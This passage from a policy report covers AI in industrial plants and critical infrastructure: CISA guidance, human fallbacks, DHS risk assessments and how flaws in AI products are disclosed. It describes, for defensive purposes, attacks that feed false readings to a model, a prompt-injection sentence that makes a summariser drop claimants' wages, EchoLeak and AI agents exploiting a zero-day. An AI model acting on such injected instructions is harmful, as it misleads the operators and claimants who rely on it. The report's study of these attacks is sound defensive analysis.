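3. Establish governance and assurance. Get senior leaders, plant engineers and security staff involved, and test the system before it touches a running plant.
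4. Build in oversight and failsafes. Keep people in charge of important decisions, and make sure the plant can run if the AI fails.

The agencies illustrate the second principle with a company that wants AI to predict the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. Before buying the system, the company decides that it should cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and should never use more than 80% of the network's capacity. Setting these targets first gives the company clear grounds to stop if the system misses them.

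However, the example lists only one risk, that the company might replace equipment too early. A generator that fails without warning would be worse, yet the imaginary company sets no numerical limit on missed failures. It also requires false alarms to be "rare" without saying how rare.

CISA and its partners recommend testing AI systems first in quick, simplified trials, then on realistic equipment that isn't serving customers, and only then in the plant itself. They acknowledge that existing international AI standards were mostly designed for IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. Operators may therefore be unable to find a certified product.

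### How AI can make a plant less safe

Data drift affects industrial models too, for example when a water company changes its pumps or starts drawing from a different river. Drift causes no obvious fault, so the operator may go on trusting the model's recommendations after they have become less accurate.

AI can also give an attacker a way around a safety measure. Suppose a controller relies on a model to recognise when a pump is running dry. An attacker who feeds the model false readings that look like those from a normally running pump disables that protection. A float switch in the tank doesn't have this weakness, because it cuts the power without relying on a model.

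False alarms are a problem even without an attacker, because they distract operators and may lead them to shut down healthy equipment. The agencies advise comparing false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a company has 200 pumps, two of which will fail in the next month. A model that catches 90% of failing pumps and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones will flag about 12 pumps, and about 10 of those will be healthy. After a few months of mostly false alarms, operators may stop checking the pumps the model flags.

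Operators can also trust AI too much. Those who rely on it may miss a danger that the model misses, and those who rarely run equipment by hand gradually forget how. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a paper by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a review of 74 studies in health care, aviation and the military, which found that people's oversight gets worse once an automated system has given them an answer. CISA and its partners want staff to practise checking the model against other evidence, including a second sensor or their own senses (an experienced operator can sometimes hear a failing bearing).

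Companies may also become dependent on vendors. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. The agencies recommend that buyers negotiate for

- a list of the software components, and an explanation of where the vendor hosts its models;
- a promise to tell customers if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
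- the ability to run the product on site, without constant access to the vendor's cloud;
- control over whether the vendor trains on the plant's data;
- a way for the operator to switch the AI features off.

The last is probably the most valuable, since it still helps if the vendor breaks its other promises or goes out of business. It is also easy to overlook when the AI is a minor feature of a new controller.

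### Language models and safety decisions

The agencies give their firmest advice on large language models (LLMs) in a table of risks: AI "such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in industrial settings and that it can make up plausible but false information.

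Elsewhere, CISA's document gives a third reason, which is that developers usually build some randomness into a language model, so the same input can produce different answers. After a thousand tests, an engineer can expect a float switch to do the same thing the next time, but a thousand good answers from a language model are weaker evidence that the next one will be good, especially in a situation the tests didn't cover.

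The wording "almost certainly" stops short of a ban, and the whole document is voluntary. The sentence also doesn't cover an operator who makes the decision but relies on a language model for the facts. If the model wrongly reports that a valve is closed, the operator may open a line that should stay shut. The agencies do warn that false information given to decision makers can create unsafe conditions. Cautious plant managers would extend the advice to that case. They might let a language model find the right page of a manual, while operators read the valve's position from the control system.

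It is less clear how far the advice covers other kinds of AI. The agencies name language models only as an example, but their table of uses includes small predictive models that help controllers maintain a known safe state. They seem willing to let a narrow, well-tested model contribute to safety. An operator could do this more safely by letting the model shut down a pump earlier than the ordinary safety system would, but never delay or cancel a shutdown.

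### Letting data out without opening a way in

A maintenance model often runs outside the plant's network, where the company or its vendor has more computing power. The simplest way to give it the plant's data is to let it log in and fetch the data itself. But then the plant's firewall has to accept connections from outside, and an intruder who takes over the model's server can use the same route to reach the controllers.

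CISA and its partners prefer a "push-based" design for supplying plant data to an AI model. A server inside the plant sends the data on a schedule to a holding area between the plant and the business network, where the model reads it. The firewall refuses connections into the plant, and the company keeps records of what passes through. The company can also send summaries, such as a pump's average vibration for each hour, instead of raw measurements, which limits what an attacker could steal.

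The agencies recommend one-way transfer of data out of the plant for stronger protection. Some plants do this with hardware that has a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so an intruder outside physically cannot send anything back. An ordinary network connection that the plant opens itself is weaker, because replies still travel back along it.

None of this protects the plant from bad advice. If an attacker corrupts the outside model, it may recommend taking a healthy pump out of service, and the firewall can't stop a person from acting on that recommendation. The design also doesn't suit a model that continuously adjusts equipment, because that model has to send commands back to the plant. It would have to run inside the plant, which also makes delays less likely. The agencies warn that AI may fail to meet the strict timing that some industrial processes need.

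### Where a person has to decide

The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. If the AI only recommends maintenance, staff can put each recommendation through the approval process they already use for changes to the plant. If it changes the control logic itself, the operator should set points at which the system must stop and request human input, such as a safety limit, a conflicting reading from another sensor, or a change in the state of the equipment.

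An operator who only watches the screen can't always step in quickly enough, and the agencies warn that a problem may escalate before anyone knows about it. The limits therefore have to work without relying on the operator. At the pumping station, a model might choose when to run the pump to use cheap electricity, but only while the water in the tank is between 3.5 and 4.5 metres deep. Outside that range, the controller would return to its old rules and call the operator. The company should also log the AI's actions under an identity of its own, so that investigators don't mistake its commands for a person's.

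Falling back to the old rules requires planning. CISA and its partners want operators to

- set thresholds of performance and safety below which the plant stops using the AI;
- make sure that each process with AI can revert to ordinary automation or manual control;
- write down how to bypass or replace the AI, and add its possible failures to the existing safety and emergency plans.

This is sound advice, but it gets harder to follow over time. A company that has used AI to schedule its pumps for ten years may no longer employ anyone who remembers the old schedule. The agencies say that human oversight helps keep staff trained for emergencies, but approving recommendations on a screen does little to prepare them to run a pump themselves. A company could rehearse the fallback instead, for example by switching the AI off for one shift each month.

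### An example: the replaced sensor

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A water company uses a model to estimate the chance that a pump will fail within 30 days, mainly from the vibration of its bearing. The model recommends an inspection when that chance is 20% or higher. When the company tested the model on records of 40 past failures, it gave a timely warning for 36 of them, or 90%.

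A healthy pump vibrates at an average of 2.0 millimetres per second. The vibration sensor breaks, and a technician installs a newer type that reads 25% lower for the same movement. Months later the bearing starts to wear, and the vibration doubles to 4.0. With the old sensor, the AI model monitoring the pump would have estimated a 35% chance of failure. The new sensor reports 3.0, so the model estimates 8% and makes no recommendation. If the company has no other protection, the pump eventually fails without warning.

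A threshold on the sensor's readings would have caught this much earlier. A healthy pump's daily average has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the company sets its alert at three standard deviations, so any average outside 1.7 to 2.3 alerts an engineer. The average is 1.5 on the first full day with the new sensor.

In a similar example, CISA and its partners apply this kind of statistical check to a maintenance model's predictions. That check would probably fail here, because the estimated risk for the healthy pump would only drop from 2% to 1%, which looks like an improvement. It makes sense to check both the readings and the predictions.

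The engineer then tests the model. She compares the new sensor with a portable meter for a few days and finds that the sensor consistently reads 25% low. She multiplies the vibration readings in the 40 old records by 0.75 and reruns the model on them. It now gives a timely warning for only 14 of the failures, or 35%. The company's rule is to stop using the model below 80%, so she switches it off.

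The manual fallback is the company's routine from before it had AI, in which someone visits the pump every two weeks with the portable meter. If a bearing takes about six weeks to go from the first signs of wear to failure, staff will have around three chances to notice. Meanwhile, the engineer corrects the new sensor's readings by dividing them by 0.75. She repeats the test, gets 36 out of 40 again, and switches the model back on. Because of the mistake, staff have had to make a few site visits.

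If all of that failed, a temperature switch on the bearing would stop the pump and start a standby pump. The switch has to be independent of the vibration sensor, because a shutdown rule that used the same sensor, with a limit of 7.5, would not act until the true vibration had reached 10.

A slower fault would be harder to catch. If a sensor gradually lost 1% of its original reading each month, the average for a healthy pump would take 15 months to fall from 2.0 to 1.7. This decline might never trigger an alert if the company kept recalculating what is normal from recent data. The company should therefore compare readings with a fixed record of the pump in good condition, and test the model on a schedule as well as after an alert.

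### The 2024 guidelines and the missing probabilities

Before the December 2025 principles, the main US advice came from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department. In April 2024, DHS published safety and security guidelines for critical infrastructure owners and operators, as President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required. The guidelines group risks into three classes, which GAO lists as attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation.

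Attacks using AI include social engineering, which means tricking people into revealing secrets or weakening security, according to Duo's *DHS Releases AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure*. Hogan Lovells' *DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure* also lists automated physical attacks. The replaced sensor would count as a failure in design and implementation, because nobody planned for how a new part would affect the model.

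In November 2024 DHS released a voluntary framework that recommends actions for each group that develops or uses AI in critical infrastructure. No comprehensive regulation of the subject existed at the time, according to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

The April guidelines drew on risk assessments. The United States recognises 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, such as energy, dams and water, and at least one federal agency leads on each. The executive order gave these agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. They delivered 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for election infrastructure, and listed more than 150 beneficial uses of AI. GAO checked the assessments for six basic steps.

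| Step | Result across the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 did so fully, 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI | All 17 did so fully |
| Identify potential risks | 16 did so partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | None did so fully |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 did so fully, 1 not at all |
| Match those measures to risks | 7 did so partly, 10 not at all |

The agencies mostly described what could go wrong and how bad it would be. Their main omission was likelihood, which only one assessment estimated. An operator needs to know both severity and likelihood to decide what to fix first. Suppose a sensor mix-up has a 10% chance of happening in a year and would cost $60,000, while a deliberate attack on the model has a 0.1% chance and would cost $2 million. On these made-up figures, the mix-up has an expected cost of $6,000 a year and the attack $2,000, so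 the mix-up deserves attention first, even though the attack would do more damage.

The lead agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, how quickly AI was changing, and a lack of data. DHS was also at fault because it hadn't instructed them to include likelihood, the level of risk, or measures matched to risks. GAO did not reveal which sector produced each assessment, because the contents might be sensitive, so a water company can't tell from the report how well its own sector did.

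CISA issued a better template in August 2024, which asked agencies to match measures to uses of AI and to quantify or rank risks, but it still didn't fully cover likelihood. GAO recommended that DHS fix this quickly, and DHS agreed, planning to finish by 31 March 2025. Trump then revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, shortly before the second round of assessments was due. DHS later told GAO that it had paused work under a related 2024 memorandum on critical infrastructure because of a wider review Trump ordered in March 2025. As of February 2026 the recommendation was still open, and DHS expected to complete it on 31 March 2027, two years later than first planned.

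### Few public incidents

Likelihood is hard to estimate because so few cases are public. CISA officials told GAO that historical data was limited and might remain so. The December 2025 principles don't describe any real incidents, and the generator company is fictional.

ARI lists several attacks, but none on a model inside a plant. In July 2025 someone put malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error. In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. These cases show that attackers are interested in AI companies and their buildings, but are weak evidence about the risk to a model inside a plant.

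The lack of public cases is weak evidence that failures are rare. A utility has little reason to publicise a failure, and may not recognise one. If a model misses a worn bearing and the pump breaks, maintenance staff will probably log the broken pump but not the model's error.

*Load-Bearing*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, compares the use of AI in critical infrastructure with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with the resulting cyber threats ever since. The paper predicts that AI will replace some of the staff who could step in when something fails, and argues that operators should build in protections before changing course becomes too expensive. The comparison is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't show how likely any particular failure is.

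### Should AI itself count as critical infrastructure?

Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI helps run the power grid but also depends on infrastructure, because its data centres need power, water and communications. In August 2026 ARI proposed that the president designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector of its own. ARI's definition of the sector includes the laboratories that develop models, the data centres that run them, the makers of specialised chips, and the services that deliver AI to customers.

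CISA has proposed four tests for designating a new sector. Its members should form a coherent group that provides common functions, a disruption should have debilitating effects on the country, existing rules should be inadequate, and the sector should benefit from the coordination that designation brings. ARI argues that AI passes all four.

ARI's best argument is that a few companies build the models on which many others rely, so one compromised model could cause trouble in banks, hospitals and government offices at once. Each company has commercial reasons to protect itself, but not to protect its competitors' customers or the substation that powers its data centre. Under ARI's proposal, a lead federal agency would coordinate the work, develop security standards and identify the most important companies. A 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents would also apply to AI companies. Designated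 sectors can get threat intelligence, security software and help with incidents, often free, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

ARI's case is weaker on the second test, whether losing AI would have a debilitating effect. Much of its evidence shows only that AI is widely used, such as a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI applications daily or several times a week. Losing a widely used tool may be only a nuisance. ARI would need evidence that essential services can't continue without AI, which depends partly on whether operators have kept their manual fallbacks.

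The government has also refused similar requests. In 2024 Biden did not add space systems or the bioeconomy to the list of critical infrastructure sectors, although CISA had suggested evaluating both. Officials said a separate space sector didn't make sense because space was already part of so many others. The same objection seems to apply to AI, which ARI itself describes as part of everything else. ARI replies that space already had regulators, while AI has none equal to its risks, and that problems such as poisoned training data and stolen weights have no parallel in other sectors. This answers the objection only in part, because a bank's AI would still fall under both the financial sector and the new one.

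A narrower proposal would avoid some of these difficulties. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends designating only AI data centres as a 17th critical infrastructure sector, under CISA, with minimum standards for cyber and physical security. Data centres are easier to define than "AI", and attackers have already attacked some of them. But protecting the buildings wouldn't address faults in the models running in them.

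Two former officials who spoke to CyberScoop expect the leading AI companies or models to come under some form of designation eventually, but foresee problems. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure risk at DHS, predicts that agencies will fight over which of them leads. Bob Kolasky, who co-wrote *Load-Bearing* and once headed CISA's risk centre, says the existing 16 sectors function in ways that are "all over the place". ARI wants CISA to lead because it already manages eight sectors. But CISA lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the Trump administration (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*), and the White House left the agency out of its AI task force (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*).

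Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that industry groups have lobbied for months to let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about US citizens. He argues that designation would lead to more funding for the industry and more surveillance, at a time when many people distrust AI companies and their data centres. The government could reduce the risk of surveillance by limiting the exchange to technical evidence of attacks, so that a company could report a hacked server but not a list of protesters.

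DHS may be able to get some of the benefits of a 17th sector without creating one. In July 2026 it introduced the ANCHOR-CI programme, which lets CISA quickly bring companies together over an emerging threat and allows its director to add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA could add a few AI laboratories to the IT sector and see whether the coordination helps. Neither this nor a 17th sector would do much for a water company that uses a model to monitor its pumps. The company already belongs to a sector, and its model is probably a small one from an equipment supplier. It would still have to check the model whenever someone replaced a sensor.

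## How flaws in AI products are reported and patched

A water company can fix a fault in its own model without telling anyone. When the fault is in a product that thousands of organisations use, they all need to know about it, preferably after a fix exists and before criminals find the fault. Researchers, software companies and governments have had a process for this since the late 1990s. The process works quite well for the ordinary code in AI products but rather poorly for trained models.

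### From discovery to public notice

Most flaws in ordinary software follow roughly this route, which specialists call coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the maker. If the maker doesn't answer, or the flaw affects several makers, the researcher can turn to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles cases on a platform called VINCE.
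2. The maker reproduces the flaw and writes a patch, while the researcher keeps quiet for an agreed period. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days.
3. A "numbering authority" reserves a CVE number, so that everyone can tell which flaw they are discussing. The authority may be the maker, a security company or a public body.
4. The authority or another specialist scores the flaw's severity from 0 to 10.
5. The maker releases the patch, and the authority publishes a record listing the affected versions.
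6. Users compare the record with what they run, and install the patch.

Attackers also read the public notices, so the last step is urgent. Often they have begun exploiting the flaw before a patch is available. In March 2026, the security company Mandiant calculated that patches came an average of seven days after exploitation began, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

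### Langflow, from report to deadline

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents. Users can write parts of an agent in Python, and the Langflow server checks whether that code is valid. Before version 1.3.0, anyone who could reach the server could submit code for checking without logging in.

Langflow checked a function by having Python define it. When Python defines a function, it works out the default values of the function's inputs, though it doesn't run the body. An attacker could put a command in place of a default value, and the server would run it.

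| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 April | VulnCheck, a security company that acts as a numbering authority, reserved the number CVE-2025-3248 |
| 7 April | VulnCheck published the record, which credits Naveen Sunkavally of the security firm Horizon3.ai and gives 1.3.0 as the first safe version |
| 5 May | CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers already exploit |
| 26 May | Deadline for US federal civilian agencies to deal with it |

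The first three dates come from the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), and the deadline comes from GCVE's *CVE-2025-3248*, an entry in a newer, European-run database. VulnCheck classed the flaw as missing authentication, presumably because Langflow is meant to run users' code and the mistake was running it for people who hadn't logged in.

VulnCheck also gave the flaw a severity score of 9.8. It used version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which for a flaw like this one adds two numbers:

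impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) = 5.87

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The 0.56 stands for a high loss, and the cube is there because the attacker could seriously damage all three of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The four factors in the second line mean that the attack works over a network, is not complicated, requires no account and doesn't need a victim to click anything. The sum is 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8. If the attacker had needed an ordinary user's account, the third factor would have been 0.62 and the score 8.8.

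This calculation would be the same if Langflow were not an AI product. The flaw was in a web server, the developers could fix it, and users could check the version number to find out whether they were safe.

### The catalogue and the three-day deadline

A CVSS score of this kind measures how bad an attack would be, but not whether anyone is attempting it. CISA started its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in 2021 to provide that information. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and users can take some clear action. For Langflow, CISA told agencies to follow the vendor's instructions, or to stop using the product if no mitigation was available.

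CISA's KEV catalogue held 1,814 flaws with due dates by early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*, an unofficial tracker. BOD 22-01, the directive that first made the catalogue binding, required civilian agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

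Organisations in general have become slower to patch flaws. According to figures from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose to 43 days, about twice Langflow's 21-day deadline.

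On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced the old directive with BOD 26-04. In CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline depends on whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker could automate every step, and whether the attacker would gain partial or total control. Cybersecurity Dive reports the deadlines for exploited flaws on machines that face the internet:

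| Can attackers automate it? | Control gained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Partial | 3 days |
| No | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| No | Partial | 2 weeks |

Agencies get more time to fix flaws that nobody has exploited yet and flaws in machines that outsiders can't reach. Some fixes can wait until the next major upgrade.

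CISA has rated the Langflow flaw as actively exploited, automatable and giving an attacker total control. Under the new rules, an agency with a Langflow server on the internet would therefore have three days to patch it instead of 21. It would also have to look for signs of an earlier intrusion, since a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA recommends that staff decide within two hours of the catalogue entry whether the case is this urgent, save the contents of the machine's memory before patching it, and finish a written report within 72 hours.

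These deadlines apply from 7 December 2026, and it is uncertain whether agencies can meet them. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for an upgrade, which supports CISA's argument that agencies will save time overall. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent, and wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep up. A vendor may also need more than three days to write a patch, in which case the agency would have to disconnect the machine.

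AI software continues to appear in the catalogue. In November 2026 CISA flagged a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for marking up medical images so that developers can train models on them. AI agents had exploited the flaw before a fix was available (a "zero-day") and obtained a "root shell", or full control of the machine, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026). Although the attackers used AI against an AI product, they took over a server, as with Langflow.

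### When the flaw is in the model

Suppose a researcher finds that a certain odd sentence in a claimant's letter makes the unemployment office's summariser leave out the claimant's wages. She tries to report the flaw in the usual way and runs into trouble at almost every step.

It isn't clear whom she should tell. The office's supplier made the summariser by further training another company's open-weight model, and hundreds of other firms may have built on the same model. The sentence may also work on unrelated models, as many hijacking attacks do. A vulnerability record for Langflow can cover every version below 1.3.0, and a scanning program can look for those versions. But models derived from a common parent have different names and no shared version numbering, and a company that rents out a model may change it without announcing a new version.

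These flaws are also awkward to score. CVSS 3.1 rates attack complexity as either low or high, and switching from low to high would reduce Langflow's score from 9.8 to 8.1. But prompt injection success rates in published tests range from 0.1% of attempts to more than 80%, and the formula doesn't include success rate. Two assessors could reasonably give the same weakness different scores, or give the same score to weaknesses whose attack success rates differ a hundredfold.

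The supplier can train the model to ignore that particular sentence, but a reworded version may still succeed, and the next round of training may bring the original problem back, so the supplier can't honestly announce that a new version fixes it. This makes publication harder to justify. When users can install a patch, a public notice helps them more than it helps attackers. Without a patch, publishing the sentence gives dishonest claimants a working method, while keeping it secret leaves other offices unaware that they should check summaries against the original claims. The researcher could reasonably publish the kind of weakness and the precaution, and give the exact wording only to developers who need it for testing.

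The CVE programme's rules don't exclude such cases. They define a vulnerability broadly enough to include behaviour that lets someone violate a security policy, and records exist for discontinued products that nobody will patch. However, the flaw has to be in an identifiable product, and the numbering authority decides whether it counts as a vulnerability. A large software company is often the authority for its own products, so it makes the first decision about flaws in its own model, although a researcher can dispute that decision.

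The CVE programme handles AI best when someone can identify a specific failure in a specific product. For example, it assigned a number to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. The number covers one route for leaking data, which Microsoft has closed, but not the tendency of language models to follow instructions in other people's emails, which remains.

CERT/CC has more freedom because it publishes notes in prose and can write about a whole class of products. In March 2020 it issued *Machine learning classifiers trained via gradient descent are vulnerable to arbitrary misclassification attack*, in effect a vulnerability notice for evasion in general. In April 2025 it published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several competing companies. These notes warn people and give vendors a common account of the problem. But a scanner can't search a network for "classifiers trained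 via gradient descent", and without a CVE number the weakness can't enter CISA's catalogue or trigger a deadline.

### Sharing information under the 2025 playbook

Organisations can also tell CISA about a weakness that fits no CVE record. The agency's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, explains how AI providers, developers and adopters can voluntarily share AI-related security information. They can pass on suspicious activity routinely, or share information after an incident or the discovery of a flaw. CISA can then compare reports and warn others who may be exposed.

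Senders control who may see the information by marking it under the Traffic Light Protocol. Red means only the named recipients may see it. Amber lets them share it within their organisation and with clients who need it, green lets them share it with the wider security community, and clear lets anyone publish it. If the bank found an email that had hijacked its assistant, it might send CISA the hidden instructions marked amber, so that other banks could test their assistants without the text becoming public.

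The bank's main legal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a company that shares threat information or defensive measures as the act requires receives confidentiality and protection from liability, antitrust claims over cooperating with competitors, and regulatory enforcement based on what it shared. Before sharing, the bank must remove personal details unrelated to the threat, such as the names of customers whose statements were in the assistant's records.

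Congress wrote the act with ordinary computer break-ins in mind. It covers information that describes a security vulnerability, meaning something that could help an attacker defeat a security control. A backdoor in the bank's fraud model very probably qualifies. A model that gives customers bad advice probably doesn't, because nobody has defeated a security control, so a company that reported this fault would have a weaker case that the act covers its report.

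The act was also due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Wiley Rein advised companies that were unsure of their protection to look for alternatives, such as confidentiality terms in a contract.

Another weakness of the playbook is that voluntary sharing depends on working relationships. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Trump administration has ended an important mechanism for collaboration at CISA and frozen many of the agency's partnerships with infrastructure operators. Companies can still send reports, but they have less reason to expect useful information in return.

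### Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave CISA 30 days to release binding directives and other guidance to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, expand programmes for AI-enabled defence, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. CISA issued BOD 26-04 on 10 June. The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the NSA, CISA and others.

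The clearinghouse's job is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real, and get patches to the people who need them. Its name is easy to misread because AI comes in mainly as the tool that finds the flaws. Companies now use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to search code, and the makers of the code receive far more reports than they can easily handle. The order doesn't mention weaknesses in trained models. The clearinghouse could have helped with Langflow, but it has no stated role in a case like that of the researcher with the odd sentence.

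The administration launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July (Steptoe, *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, 2026), 12 days after the deadline. In its announcement, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities.

In August, CISA gave more detail about Gold Eagle, an extra channel for reports produced with AI. Gold Eagle screens incoming reports, checks whether they are valid and removes duplicates, and those that meet the standards for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, according to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. People with ordinary reports should keep using VINCE directly, and a company under attack should still use the existing incident channels.

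Removing duplicates is useful because if 40 companies use similar models to scan the same open-source library, its volunteer maintainers may get 40 reports of one flaw. Katie Moussouris, who heads the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse which validated and merged reports before they reached maintainers would have "real value if it is executed well". Dan Lorenc of the software company Chainguard thinks the government could help most by telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. He considers the worry about bogus reports a little outdated, because organisations have become better at telling real flaws from ones a model made up.

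Lorenc and Moussouris both doubt that Gold Eagle will see most flaws. Participation is voluntary, and Lorenc expects people to keep reporting flaws to the maker first. Moussouris says that CERT/CC lacks the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also worries about gathering so many unpatched flaws in one database, since an intruder who got into it would not need to look for flaws elsewhere.

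Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, a company that secures AI-written code, sees no need for Gold Eagle. He would rather the government restaffed CISA, which Congress had assigned much of this work, and he thinks private companies are doing well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and Chainguard have each set up projects to coordinate work on flaws. His point about CISA seems stronger than his point about private companies. A private project can help a library's maintainers write a patch, but it can't tell a water company which flaws a foreign intelligence service is using. CISA can, and it already has relationships with researchers that the Treasury doesn't.

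Gold Eagle's value should be measurable if the Treasury records how long flaws take to be patched with and without it. In August, Moussouris urged the government to set that baseline immediately.

### A separate register, or more in CVE

None of these arrangements gives weaknesses in models a permanent public record. In the March 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes that protect researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure for sending each report to every company it may affect. They also count problems other than security vulnerabilities as flaws, such as a model treating some groups of people unfairly. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2024 Senate bill that Congress did not pass, would have brought AI vulnerabilities into the existing CVE system and created a separate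 public database of AI incidents.

A separate register is attractive because its designers could start from how models fail. Each entry could list the parent model, the number of attack attempts, the share that succeeded, and the other models the attack works on. The register could also include faults that involve no attacker, which CVE can't do without changing its purpose.

But a new register would protect people only if somebody acted on it. Scanning tools, software inventories and CISA's deadlines all identify flaws by CVE number, and CISA publishes ratings of exploitation, automation and impact for each CVE. A small security team, such as two specialists at a state unemployment office, is unlikely to check a second list every morning. A new register would also need analysts, who are already scarce.

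CVE may be easier to extend than its critics suppose. The Langflow record consists of a section by VulnCheck and one that CISA added, with CISA's own ratings and the date of the catalogue entry. An AI testing institute could add a section in the same way, giving success rates and a fingerprint of the model's weights. Different databases can also share numbers. GCVE lists the Langflow flaw as GCVE-0-2025-3248, so anyone can match it to the original CVE record.

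The most practical arrangement is probably to give CVE numbers to weaknesses an attacker can exploit in a named model, and to keep a separate register, linked to CVE, for faults that involve no attack, such as unfairness and bad advice. General weaknesses such as evasion would stay in CERT/CC's notes.

Even then, it would be unclear what users must do about a numbered weakness that has no patch. CISA's instruction for Langflow was to apply a mitigation or stop using the product. If CISA added a widespread form of prompt injection to its catalogue on the same terms, a federal office could have as little as three days to fix a flaw its supplier can't, or else switch off its assistant. CISA would need to accept a different kind of remedy, such as removing the assistant's ability to send email, and explain how an agency could show that it had done so.

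## Turning advice into requirements that can be checked

A federal office that removes its AI assistant's ability to send email in response to a prompt injection warning may later have to prove that it did so. Most of the guidance doesn't help much with this because the agencies wrote it as recommendations, which suggest something worth doing but leave readers to judge how much is enough. A control, by contrast, describes a safeguard precisely enough that two auditors examining the same system should reach the same verdict. It specifies who must do what, to which part of the system, how often, and what evidence they must keep.

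### "Protect model weights" as a control

The joint deployment advice of April 2024 tells organisations to protect model weights, and suggests encrypting them and limiting access to a few people. Suppose the state unemployment office encrypts the main copy of its summariser's weights but not the backup, and gives five administrators access. An auditor can't determine whether the office has followed the advice, because it doesn't specify how many people may have access or whether backups must be encrypted.

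The office could turn the advice into a control like this one, in which the numbers are illustrative:

> The system owner shall keep every copy of the weights encrypted, including backups. The owner shall let only the model server and two named administrators read them, and shall require both administrators to approve any export. The owner shall review the access list every 30 days. The owner shall also block transfers of more than 5 gigabytes an hour out of the storage zone, alerting the security team within 15 minutes.

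| Part of the control | Evidence the office keeps | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | A list of all copies, with their settings | Try to read a backup without the key |
| Access | The access list | Log in as a caseworker and try to open the file |
| Export | Signed approvals | Match every export in the log to two approvals |
| Review | Dated reviews, with the accounts removed | Look for people who have left but are still on the list |
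| Transfer limit | The firewall rule and past alerts | Send out a 6-gigabyte dummy file and time the alert |

NIST's manual for assessors, SP 800-53A, describes three methods: examining records, interviewing staff and testing the system. Testing matters most here because a file's access list can look correct even when an old maintenance account can still open the file.

A control can be easy to test and still be inadequate. If the summariser's weights take up 140 gigabytes, a thief who sent out 4 gigabytes an hour would have the whole model in 35 hours without exceeding the limit, and the office would still pass its audit. A monthly cap would prevent this, but an auditor who works only from the written control has no reason to suggest one.

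### NIST's profile and overlays

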